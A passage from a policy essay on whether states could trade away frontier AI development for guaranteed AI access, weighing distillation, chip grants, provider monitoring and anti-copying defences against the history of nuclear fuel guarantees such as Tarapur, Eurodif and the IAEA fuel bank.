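AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The hotline's engineers might also want to use distillation, so that clinics without an internet connection could keep a small triage model on a laptop. An agreement that banned all distillation would prevent this, and one that allowed it for health care would need someone to check what else the small model had learned.

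Evidence that rivals use distillation has grown quickly in 2026, though most of it comes from the developers complaining of it. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

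The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, and they believe the Chinese government likely knew. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

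There are reasons to discount some of these claims. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Some experts argue that distillation alone cannot explain how fast the Chinese models have improved, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*. Anthropic itself says that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

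All the accused companies already had researchers and large computing clusters. Their cases show that distillation can help a laboratory that is close behind the leaders, but they are much weaker evidence about a country starting from nothing. That is mildly reassuring for a leader dealing with the country in the hotline example, but not for one dealing with a state that has a strong programme to give up.

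The accused companies were also breaking the rules, whereas a state given hosted access under an agreement would be a legitimate customer with heavy traffic. If 20,000 nurses each asked the hotline 50 questions a day, they would generate a million exchanges a day, compared with nearly three million at the peak of the Alibaba campaign. The hotline would pass Alibaba's total of 151 million in about five months. The ministry would also have to keep the answers, because they belong in patients' medical records. The provider therefore could not tell from the volume of use whether anyone was distilling its model.

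The provider might be able to tell from the content of the queries whether a customer is using the answers to train its own model. Answers about fevers and wounds would teach a smaller model to triage patients, but not much mathematics or programming, which are among the skills the agencies say Chinese companies have sought. If the ministry's account started sending thousands of programming problems, the provider would have good reason to ask why. A general subscription covering schools, universities and software companies would be much harder to judge, since those customers ask about programming anyway.

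### Chips for use are also chips for training

The same chips can run a finished model or train a new one. Suppose the leader grants a state 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, so that its hospitals and businesses can run models. Each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Training would use only some of this speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. With 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs

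*100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second*

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The state could match that in

*5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds*

or about 145 days. A grant for use is therefore also a grant for training, unless somebody checks what the chips are doing. Newer chips would shorten the time. Copying the scale of a training run does not reproduce the model, of course, since the state would also need the data and the engineers, and by the time it finished the frontier would have moved on.

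The simplest protection is a smaller grant, which works very well for a single service. If each of the hotline's million daily questions involves 5,000 tokens, and the model uses 200 billion of its weights for each token at about two operations per weight, the hotline needs 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a day. Chips that answer questions as they arrive are often idle, but even if they average only 10 per cent of their full speed, about 230 chips would be enough.

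The protection disappears as the country uses AI more widely. If each of its ten million residents used 100,000 tokens a day, which is plausible once AI agents do long tasks for them, the country would need about 46,000 chips. The table shows how long grants of different sizes would take to reach Grok 4's scale, and to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold set by a US executive order in October 2023.

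| Chips granted | What they could serve | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | The nurses' hotline | 34 years | 172 years |
| 10,000 | Many public services | 289 days | 4 years |
| 46,000 | Heavy use by every resident | 63 days | 315 days |
| 100,000 | Heavy use and some exports of computing | 29 days | 145 days |

The more chips a leading state offers, the closer the recipient gets to having enough for a frontier AI programme. A few hundred chips would be of little benefit, but a leader that promised enough for a whole economy would need to monitor them. The United States has had to consider this in its chip deals with Gulf states.

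It is easier to monitor how chips are used if they sit in a cloud provider's data centre. Clare and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify their customers' workloads and check that nobody is training a high-risk model on shared compute. Training tends to look different from running a finished model, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly for weeks, while a finished model runs on a small group of chips and its workload rises and falls with the time of day.

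The difference between training and inference is fading. Developers now train many models partly by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. A state could also use its chips to run a strong open-weight model and save the answers for distillation, which looks like ordinary use. The provider would see nothing unusual until the state trained a model on the results, which it could do on other chips.

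A data centre can serve users from other countries, as reports of Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asia suggest. The supplier of an AI benefit would therefore need to know who the recipient's customers are, as well as what the recipient itself does.

### Models that help with AI research

A recipient can also use a hosted model to help develop a new one. The hosted model can write the software that keeps a training run going, suggest changes to the new model's design, and analyse the results of experiments. This differs from distillation because the new model is not trained on the hosted model's answers, so a provider that has stopped distillation may not have stopped this use.

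Anthropic attributed some of this to Alibaba in its September report. According to Infobae, the company said Alibaba had used Claude to develop its internal training infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write, analyse and refine software for its internal projects. Anthropic had already listed such use among the ways Chinese laboratories keep up. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, continued access to American models for AI research helps these laboratories approach parity.

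Nobody has published a good measurement of how much access to the models speeds a rival up. The cases show that competitors find the models useful, but not how far behind they would be without them. I expect the effect to grow as the models get better at research, whereas distillation is limited by what the original model can do. The effect also depends on how many chips the rival has. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run experiments to see which ideas work. A state with only a few hundred chips could therefore test few ideas, even with an excellent AI research assistant.

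Compute is the best place to apply restrictions because distillation and AI-assisted research both help a state more if it has a large cluster. If the leader offered hosted access but no chips, the state would have little compute for using the knowledge that leaked through that access. Offering chips as well would make both more dangerous, because the state could use the chips to apply that knowledge.

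It is also hard to forbid research help without forbidding ordinary work. Building software for a hospital database involves many of the same tasks as building it for a training cluster, such as moving files, fixing errors and dividing work among machines. The provider could refuse requests that are plainly about training large models, but a careful engineer could split the work into pieces that look like something else. Refusing would also stop the country's universities from teaching the subject.

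### Which limits exist today

Providers already monitor hosted models on a large scale. According to Xataka, Anthropic says it blocked 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation that the agencies want providers to look for, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies also recommend stricter identity checks. These checks would be more useful under an agreement between states, since the recipient would have a strong reason to register its users.

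However, monitoring has been slow to stop determined users. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over about three months, so either it detected the campaign late or blocked accounts kept reappearing. Monitoring also can't track answers after they leave the provider's computers. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A recipient government could keep all its promises while a university or hospital in the country sold its transcripts.

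Another option is to share an older model, which requires no new technology. Justen suggests models one to three generations behind the leader's best, which might still be better than anything on the market if governments kept the newest models secret. If a new generation arrived every six months, the shared models would be six to eighteen months behind, while the International AI Safety Report estimated that free open-weight models were less than a year behind. A model one generation old would probably still be worth something as an incentive, but one three generations old would be worth less than the free models.

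Older models may also have weaker protection. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences harder to get past and switched to an older model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of them, a case of distillation, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This may be because the newest safeguards are better, though the newest models had also been available for less time. Either way, a leader that shared an old model would want to put new safeguards on it.

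Providers can also limit what a model outputs. Filters that block dangerous answers are in everyday use, but they prevent misuse more than copying, since someone copying a model wants its ordinary good answers. To make copying harder, several providers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning or show only a summary, because the full reasoning makes excellent training material. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller models trained on summaries from commercial frontier models still picked up some of their ability.

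Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a provider, which wants its answers to be useful but hard to learn from, and a copier, which chooses the answers it learns most from. If *v* measures how much a copier learns from an answer, the provider's best response is to change the probability of giving that answer as follows:

*new probability ∝ usual probability × e<sup>−λv</sup>*

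The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ sets how strongly the provider protects its model. With λ at zero, the model answers as usual. As λ rises, it avoids the answers that teach a copier the most. A copier does the opposite, giving more weight to answers with a high *v*. Answers that teach a copier a lot are often ones that users would find clear and helpful, so more protection tends to make answers worse.

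Earlier tests of such defences assumed that a copier learns equally from every answer. When Allouah and colleagues let the copier choose how much to learn from each answer, its accuracy against the best existing defences was about 50% higher on two sets of mathematics problems. They conclude that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop". Their own defence, which needs less computation, performed nearly as well as the best existing ones in this harder test. The experiments used small models and only mathematics, so they don't show how well a full-sized laboratory would do at copying a model.

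Another approach lets the model reason normally, then rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), two small open models learned less from the rewritten reasoning than from the original. Telling the strong model to produce unhelpful reasoning in one step hardly worked, since models trained on it stayed within 3 per cent of their accuracy with normal reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can noticeably lower the quality of what the user reads. These methods are still at the research stage.

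The American agencies nonetheless recommend a rougher version of the idea now. According to Help Net Security, providers can vary their answers to suspected copiers, reduce the depth of reasoning, or send the suspects to a weaker model without telling them. That might be reasonable against fraudulent accounts, but it would be a poor way to treat a state that had given up its AI programme in return for access. If an automated detector flagged a nurse's hotline, the nurse would get worse advice without knowing it, and the government would probably stop trusting the arrangement if it found out.

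Throttling, which limits how fast the recipient can use the model or how many copies it can run at once, also exists today. It does little against distillation, since someone distilling the model can take longer. It should work better against AI research, which benefits from many agents working at the same time. The hotline gets about 12 questions a second, and if each takes 30 seconds to answer, it needs around 350 copies of the model on average and more at busy times. A cap of 1,000 copies would suit the hotline, but it would also let the state use several hundred of them for programming at night, when few nurses call.

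Controls built into the chips would be the most useful limit for a state that wanted chips on its own territory. Justen imagines hardware that allows only training runs below a certain size, or only runs that avoid certain kinds of data. Such chips could serve an economy without a foreign provider watching every task. Clare and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these controls still needed substantial research into whether they would work and what their drawbacks would be. A government with physical possession of the chips would also have years to look for a way around the controls. Until engineers have tested the controls against such attacks, the leader should assume that any chip it ships abroad can be used for training.

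### Protection makes the benefit easier to withdraw

The most effective limits today are hosting the model abroad, monitoring its use, and keeping the power to end access. All three also make it easier for the leader to break its promise, because a provider that can cut off a state for cheating can also cut off an honest one over a trade dispute. India kept the CIRUS reactor running on its own uranium after Canada withdrew. A supplier of hosted AI wants to prevent that kind of independence, but a recipient worried about losing access would want it.

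Monitoring also reduces the recipient's privacy. To check for distillation, the provider has to see what nurses ask about their patients, what officials ask about the budget, and perhaps what diplomats ask about the provider's own government. Xataka remarks on how much Anthropic can see of the activity on its service. In March 2026 the company quietly introduced checks for signs such as Chinese time zones and links to Chinese AI companies, and removed them after a researcher discovered them and critics objected. If customers object to a private company's hidden checks, a foreign ministry will object more strongly to checks that its own treaty allows.

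The leader could instead give the recipient something it can keep, such as a model's weights, but these go out of date. Suppose, as before, that hosted access is worth 50 a year for ten years and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, which makes it worth about 293 in total. The weights of the same model are also worth 50 in the first year, and nobody can take them away, but they lose half their value each year as better models appear, so their total value is about 100. A recipient that just wanted to use the model would prefer the weights only if it thought the hosted service had less than about a two-in-three chance of surviving each year.

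A recipient that wanted to restart its own programme would value the weights much more, but the leader would least want to give them to such a recipient. A government that insists on weights might therefore distrust the leader, or it might want to build frontier AI itself. The leader often could not tell which. The same doubt applies to chips, although they lose their value more slowly than weights.

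Some benefits avoid this conflict. Money paid in advance does little to help the recipient build frontier AI as long as chip sales are controlled, and the leader cannot take it back. The same is true of a licence to manufacture a medicine, or a power station built with the proceeds of AI. A leader could combine these with hosted access, so that a recipient that lost the access would still have something. But a medicine or a power station does less for a government that wanted to build AI to avoid depending on other countries for it. Such a government would most like to receive something close to the AI it has agreed not to build.

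## Why guarantees of nuclear fuel won few takers

Some governments dislike importing reactor fuel because the supplier can stop selling it, and others dislike renting foreign AI for the same reason. Since the 1970s, nuclear suppliers and the IAEA have offered guarantees to governments worried about fuel supply, hoping they would then see no need to enrich uranium themselves. Few states have given up anything in return, and there is no public record of any state drawing on the two international reserves, in Russia and Kazakhstan.

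### Why a supplier would promise fuel

A typical power reactor has a third of its fuel replaced every year or two. A government that cannot count on deliveries has a legitimate reason to build its own enrichment plant, but enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 units of work, if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. Most of the work is done early, when the plant removes most of the uranium-238. By the time the uranium has reached 4.5 per cent, a normal level for reactor fuel, only about 24 kilograms remain and the plant has done about 147 of the 193 units. A state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel and a working plant therefore needs to do only about a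 quarter of the work to produce weapons-grade uranium.

A secure supply of fuel removes a state's respectable reason for building its own fuel plant, which makes building one look suspicious. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, a 2026 profile of the IAEA's fuel reserve, attributes this argument to Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary. A guarantee could therefore help the supplier even if no state ever used it.

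### Tarapur

General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. Unlike CIRUS, they needed enriched uranium, which India could not make. In August 1963, the United States and India made a thirty-year agreement to supply it, whose text appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971).

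The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. India agreed to buy it from the United States and to run the station on nothing else, apart from plutonium recovered from the same fuel. India could hold only enough to fill the reactors, plus any extra that both governments thought necessary for efficient running. The promise covered three decades, but India had only one lawful supplier and no right to build up a reserve in case that supplier stopped selling.

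India's 1974 nuclear test did not break the terms of American fuel supply to the Tarapur power station, because the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. The United States nevertheless asked for and received a clarification that India would use American fuel only at Tarapur. Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to refuse fuel export licences for any state, other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states, that had not opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. States had two years to comply. India was willing to accept inspectors at Tarapur but not at all its other facilities.

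That June, Carter promised India's prime minister every effort "consistent with American law" to maintain the fuel supplies, according to ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium*. The qualification mattered because American law had changed.

India had applied for two further shipments, each a year's supply, in September 1978 and August 1979, and asked for delivery of both before the two years ran out. The commission did not decide until the two years were over. A State Department lawyer blamed the delay entirely on the American government in a memorandum printed in the U.S. Senate's hearing record, *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Meanwhile India ran the reactors below capacity to save fuel, and the previous year's supply had to go by air. By August 1979 the station had almost no fresh fuel left.

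In May 1980 the commission voted unanimously against both licences. Carter's national security adviser warned him that the vote would make it harder to win over Congress (Brzezinski, 1980, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Carter wrote in the margin that he was "also concerned about the wisdom of the earlier decision", but he approved the shipments on 19 June.

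Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, gave Congress his reasons for sending India 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. He wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also feared that India would say the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and use that to justify reprocessing the fuel it already had. The State Department added that India might end inspections at Tarapur, which would be the first withdrawal of IAEA safeguards anywhere.

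Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told the senators that this was blackmail. He described the spent fuel at Tarapur, which contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, as a kind of hostage. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so this was enough for about 125, though reactor plutonium is awkward to use in weapons. India had much the same protection as Ukraine had while it still held warheads, because its supplier had something to lose by cutting off fuel.

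Congress could block the fuel shipments to India only if both houses voted against them. The House voted 298 to 97 to block them, according to *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India*, by the environmental group LCV. The Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking them, after Carter had telephoned about half a dozen senators. If two of the 48 had changed sides, Congress would have blocked the shipments.

India received only one of the two shipments. In April 1981, the government told parliament that the American administration had promised Congress to apply the 1978 law to all later shipments (Lok Sabha, 1981). The following year, India's foreign minister, Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha that a law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963 (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982).

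The United States and India settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel. Jayita Sarkar's *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* finds that Washington had chosen France by late 1979, partly to keep the Soviet Union from taking over the contract. In July 1982 the United States formally proposed that France deliver the fuel, with the 1963 terms otherwise unchanged. But France then asked for safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, and Rao rejected this as the same demand the Americans had made. The governments amended the agreement on 30 November 1982, and French fuel arrived the following May. After 1993 India bought fuel for Tarapur from China and later from Russia.

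Both sides had a case. India had carried out the 1974 test despite the American warning. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), which defended the American position, argued that India was already in breach by claiming that from 1993 it could use Tarapur's plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. India could reply that it had kept its promises at the power station and that the Americans were punishing it for something it had done elsewhere.

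Whoever was right, a third government deciding whether to rely on a guarantee could see that a supplier's legislature had added a condition fifteen years into a thirty-year contract, and that each delivery had depended on a new decision by officials and politicians. It could also see that India eventually got its fuel. But the dispute caused years of uncertainty and reduced output at the station, which one member of the Indian parliament said was running at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity.

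### Iran's share in a French enrichment plant

Iran tried to secure its fuel by owning part of an enrichment plant. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, Eurodif, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the output. In 1977 Iran paid a further $180 million for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* cites a report that Iran owned 40 per cent of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif.

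The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power, so Tehran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. French companies claimed damages, and the dispute over the loan and the cancelled contracts lasted more than a decade. By July 1991 the two governments were ready to sign a settlement. French newspapers then reported that Iran's foreign minister had asked at the last moment for enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

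According to a French explanation reposted by the Iranian site Akhbarboom, the 1991 accords gave Iran a share of the dividends but no access to the technology and no right to take away enriched uranium. In Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009), a spokeswoman for the French company Areva said Iran had never received "a single gram". The French plant was then producing a quarter of the world's enriched uranium.

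Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted, but it is weak evidence of a broken promise, because Iran itself cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Belgium and Spain, which held 11 per cent each, took fuel from Eurodif for years. The case is better evidence that a shareholder gets dividends but can take uranium out of the plant only if the host country's government agrees.

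### The Tehran reactor swap

In 2009 Iran was running out of fuel for a small research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The United States had supplied the reactor in the 1960s, and Argentina had made its most recent fuel, enriched to just under 20 per cent. By 2009 Iran could enrich uranium itself, but only to about 3.5 per cent.

American, French and Russian negotiators proposed that Iran ship out about 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, which Russia would enrich further and France would turn into about 120 kilograms of reactor fuel for Iran. Lowry recounts in an article for the anti-nuclear group WISE that Iran and the other governments reached a preliminary agreement on 1 October 2009 that Iran would send three-quarters of its low-enriched uranium abroad. For about a year Iran would have had too little left to make a bomb, and the governments could have used that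 time to negotiate a broader settlement.

The trouble was the order of the steps, because Iran would have to hand over its uranium first and wait about a year for the fuel. It would also have to trust France, which it already accused of withholding uranium. Iran asked instead to exchange uranium for fuel at the same time, in batches, on its own soil. The other governments refused because most of the stock would have stayed in Iran during the exchange.

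In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, saying that it needed fuel for the reactor. Enriching to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey until the fuel arrived. But Iran's stock had roughly doubled by then and it meant to go on enriching, so the United States and its partners rejected this deal too and obtained new United Nations sanctions in June. A shortage of a hundred-odd kilograms of reactor fuel had given Iran a civilian reason for the step that most worried other governments. That enrichment was not limited until the 2015 nuclear deal.

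It is unclear whether Iran ever meant to accept. Its leaders disagreed, and a government that wanted to keep the option of building weapons would have behaved much as Iran did. Still, under the offer Iran, the less trusting side, had to go first, which gave opponents in Tehran an easy argument against it.

### Talks that produced no guarantee

Governments had noticed the problem long before 2009. In 1977, as suppliers tightened their conditions after India's test, the Carter administration started an international evaluation of the nuclear fuel cycle, and dozens of countries took part. According to the IAEA Bulletin, participants at the final conference in Vienna in February 1980 declared that they had identified ways to strengthen assurances of supply while minimising the risk of proliferation. The study did not commit any government to act, and three months later the American commission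 refused the licences for Tarapur.

The IAEA's board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply the same year. France's delegate told the IAEA's 1980 general conference that France wanted an organised market with a guaranteed supply at a reasonable price. The committee's members agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. According to a United Nations conference paper, their work programme had eight provisional headings, and members listed topics under them without first seeking agreement on which to include.

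The committee broke up in 1987 with no agreed principles. Buyers wanted protection against conditions that a supplier added after signing, while suppliers wanted to remain free to add them in case another country followed India's example. The committee worked by consensus, so either side could block the other, and neither had much reason to give way. By then uranium was also cheap and plentiful, which made the buyers' fears less urgent.

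### Two reserves

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, revived the idea in 2003, after inspectors had learned of Iran's enrichment work. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, counts about twelve proposals over the next four years. Four took effect. Britain promised not to interrupt enrichment services that its companies had contracted to supply, the United States set aside its own stock, and two reserves came under IAEA rules.

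The first reserve is at Angarsk, in Siberia. Russia produced the uranium, paid for it and still owns it, but has authorised the IAEA to transfer it to a state that meets the conditions. The second is the IAEA's own bank at the Ulba metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if IAEA members raised another $100 million.

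| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA bank |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Who paid | Russia | Donors, about $150 million |
| Owner of the stock | Russia | IAEA |
| Location | Russia | Kazakhstan |
| Stocked by | December 2010 | December 2019 |
| Known withdrawals | None | None |

The American government gave the bank about as much as Buffett did, according to Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium*. The European Union gave $32 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $20 million between them, Norway $5 million, and Kazakhstan about $400,000. The money should last twenty years. When the last delivery arrived, the IAEA said the stock was enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three of its regular refuellings. Al Bayan still reported a stock of 90 tonnes in May 2026.

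Filling the fuel bank took thirteen years from Buffett's offer. Negotiations with Kazakhstan alone lasted nearly three and a half years. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the uranium has to cross other countries. The first shipment, 32 cylinders from France, went by lorry to a French port, by sea to Russia and then by train, and took more than four weeks (The Diplomat, 2019). Russia has agreed not to interfere with the bank's cargoes, and a 2017 agreement with China opened a second route.

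A state can buy from the bank if it meets four conditions, which Rauf sets out:

- something has disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to one of its power stations;
- it cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- it has IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and is complying with them;
- it has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes.

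The supply agreement also requires that the latest IAEA report found no diversion of the buyer's declared material and that no safeguards issue concerning the buyer is before the IAEA's board. The buyer needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further or pass it on, and its agreement on where and how to reprocess the spent fuel. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls. The bank stores the uranium as uranium hexafluoride, so the buyer must also find one of the few factories that can turn it into fuel rods.

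### What the buyers objected to

Buyers objected first to the condition that some suppliers attached. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters assure fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Many governments without enrichment or reprocessing plants saw this as a demand to give up part of the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while states that already had plants kept theirs. Even governments with no plans to enrich objected.

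The fuel bank's designers dropped the demand that states give up enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, it stressed that the guarantee would add to states' rights and would not limit their choices. A state may buy from the bank and still build an enrichment plant. This made the bank acceptable, but the donors paid $150 million without getting any promise of restraint. They were relying on governments to decide that enrichment was no longer worth the trouble. The United Arab Emirates did renounce enrichment in 2009, but under a nuclear co-operation agreement with the United States, before the bank existed.

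A second complaint was that suppliers would judge who qualified. The main exporters of nuclear fuel sit on the IAEA's board, and a state with an open safeguards issue before the board cannot buy from the bank. In the two best-known disputes, the bank would not have helped India, which did not accept inspection of all its facilities in 1980, or Iran, whose case was before the board in 2009. The guarantee protects a state whose supplier cuts it off over a trade quarrel or a war, but not one cut off over its own nuclear programme. Suppliers would say that this is the purpose of the rule, and they have a point, but it excludes the governments most likely to want their own enrichment plant.

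Buyers also feared that suppliers would add conditions later, as Congress had done to India. The same concern arose inside the IAEA. Exporting countries usually attach a right of consent, known as a "flag", to the uranium they sell, so the buyer must ask before passing it on. Some suppliers wanted the IAEA to respect their flags on uranium it bought for the bank. The agency's staff refused, because a supplier with a flag could veto a release. But according to Rauf, the model agreement still subjects the uranium to whatever the IAEA must do to meet its obligations to the countries of origin. Buyers are therefore protected from a veto only if the IAEA buys solely from sellers who waive their flags, as Rauf urged it to do.

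### The market as the better guarantee

The usual reply to these complaints was that most states did not need a guarantee. In 2015 China, France, Russia, the United States and the European company Urenco all sold enrichment commercially. Together they could produce more than the world used, so a buyer that one supplier refused could go to another. Rauf notes that the market supplied more than 380 refuellings a year, so the bank's three were less than 1 per cent of that.

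Some invented numbers show how little the bank adds. Suppose that losing a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year would cost a country $480 million in replacement electricity. If the country is on good terms with everyone, there might be a 1 in 500 chance each year that every supplier refuses it. If the bank then delivers nine times out of ten, its yearly value to that country is

*$480 million × 0.002 × 0.9 = $864,000*

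A country in dispute over its nuclear programme might face a 1 in 10 chance of refusal, but the same dispute would probably make it ineligible. If the bank would serve it one time in a hundred, its yearly value is

*$480 million × 0.1 × 0.01 = $480,000*

Neither sum would change a government's mind about an enrichment plant. The bank is most reliable for countries that hardly need it, so its record is hard to interpret. No country has drawn on the reserve, which could mean that it deters countries from building plants or that it makes no difference.

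The argument that states can rely on the market for nuclear fuel has become weaker since 2015. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until 2028, and Russia restricted its exports to the United States in return. Even Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, now wants its own reserve. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the government plans to set aside uranium deposits and part of its output for domestic use, and to keep spare fuel at each power station.

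The bank's founders meant it to make Iranian enrichment unnecessary, but it may end up storing uranium that Iran has already enriched. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that negotiators have discussed Kazakhstan as a custodian for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Al Bayan puts that stock at about 440 kilograms and cites specialists who warn that the bank has neither the legal basis nor the facilities to hold it.

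### What made a guarantee stronger

The four features that helped, or whose absence hurt, are these:

- **Several suppliers.** France could rescue Tarapur because the two governments agreed to amend a contract that had tied India to one seller. India's later purchases from China and Russia point the same way. With enough competing sellers a state hardly needs any other guarantee, as long as they do not all refuse for the same reason.
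- **Stock already produced.** Iran's rights at Eurodif were a claim on future output, and the 2009 swap offered fuel about a year after Iran had handed over its uranium. Angarsk and the IAEA bank hold uranium that exists. Storage is easy because low-enriched uranium keeps for many years, which a stored AI model would not. The safest stock is the buyer's own, and the 1963 agreement kept India's small.
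- **Neutral custody.** The uranium at Eurodif was on French soil and under French law. The IAEA owns the Kazakh stock, and the host has no say in who receives it. Angarsk is weaker here, since the uranium is Russian property in Russia, though Russia has given its consent in advance.
- **Release by fixed criteria.** Each delivery to Tarapur depended on a commission, a president and two houses of Congress. A state applying to the IAEA bank can read the conditions beforehand, although the one about safeguards still leaves the board room for judgement.

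All four reduce the supplier's leverage. Senator Abraham Ribicoff told the 1980 hearings that continued shipments to India would weaken America's "carrot-and-stick approach", and a supplier that cannot stop deliveries can no longer threaten to do so. The IAEA's rules are a compromise: a buyer loses its claim if it breaks its safeguards agreement, but not if it quarrels with a supplier over something else. Someone still has to decide whether a breach has taken place, so the compromise will not reassure a buyer that distrusts the IAEA's board.

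## Whether a promise of AI access can be believed

Because the United States leads in models and chips, a state that gave up frontier development in return for AI access would usually be relying on Washington. American policy on who may buy AI has changed several times since January 2025, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two leading models for 18 days.

### What Washington has asked of its customers

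In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Canada and France, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries faced caps, which the White House put at about 50,000 advanced chips each. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy.

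A cap of 50,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 would have slowed a national AI programme without ruling it out, since a country with that many could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about 290 days. The administration offered governments nothing in exchange for a promise not to develop frontier AI.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of its limits applied, saying it had "stifled American innovation".

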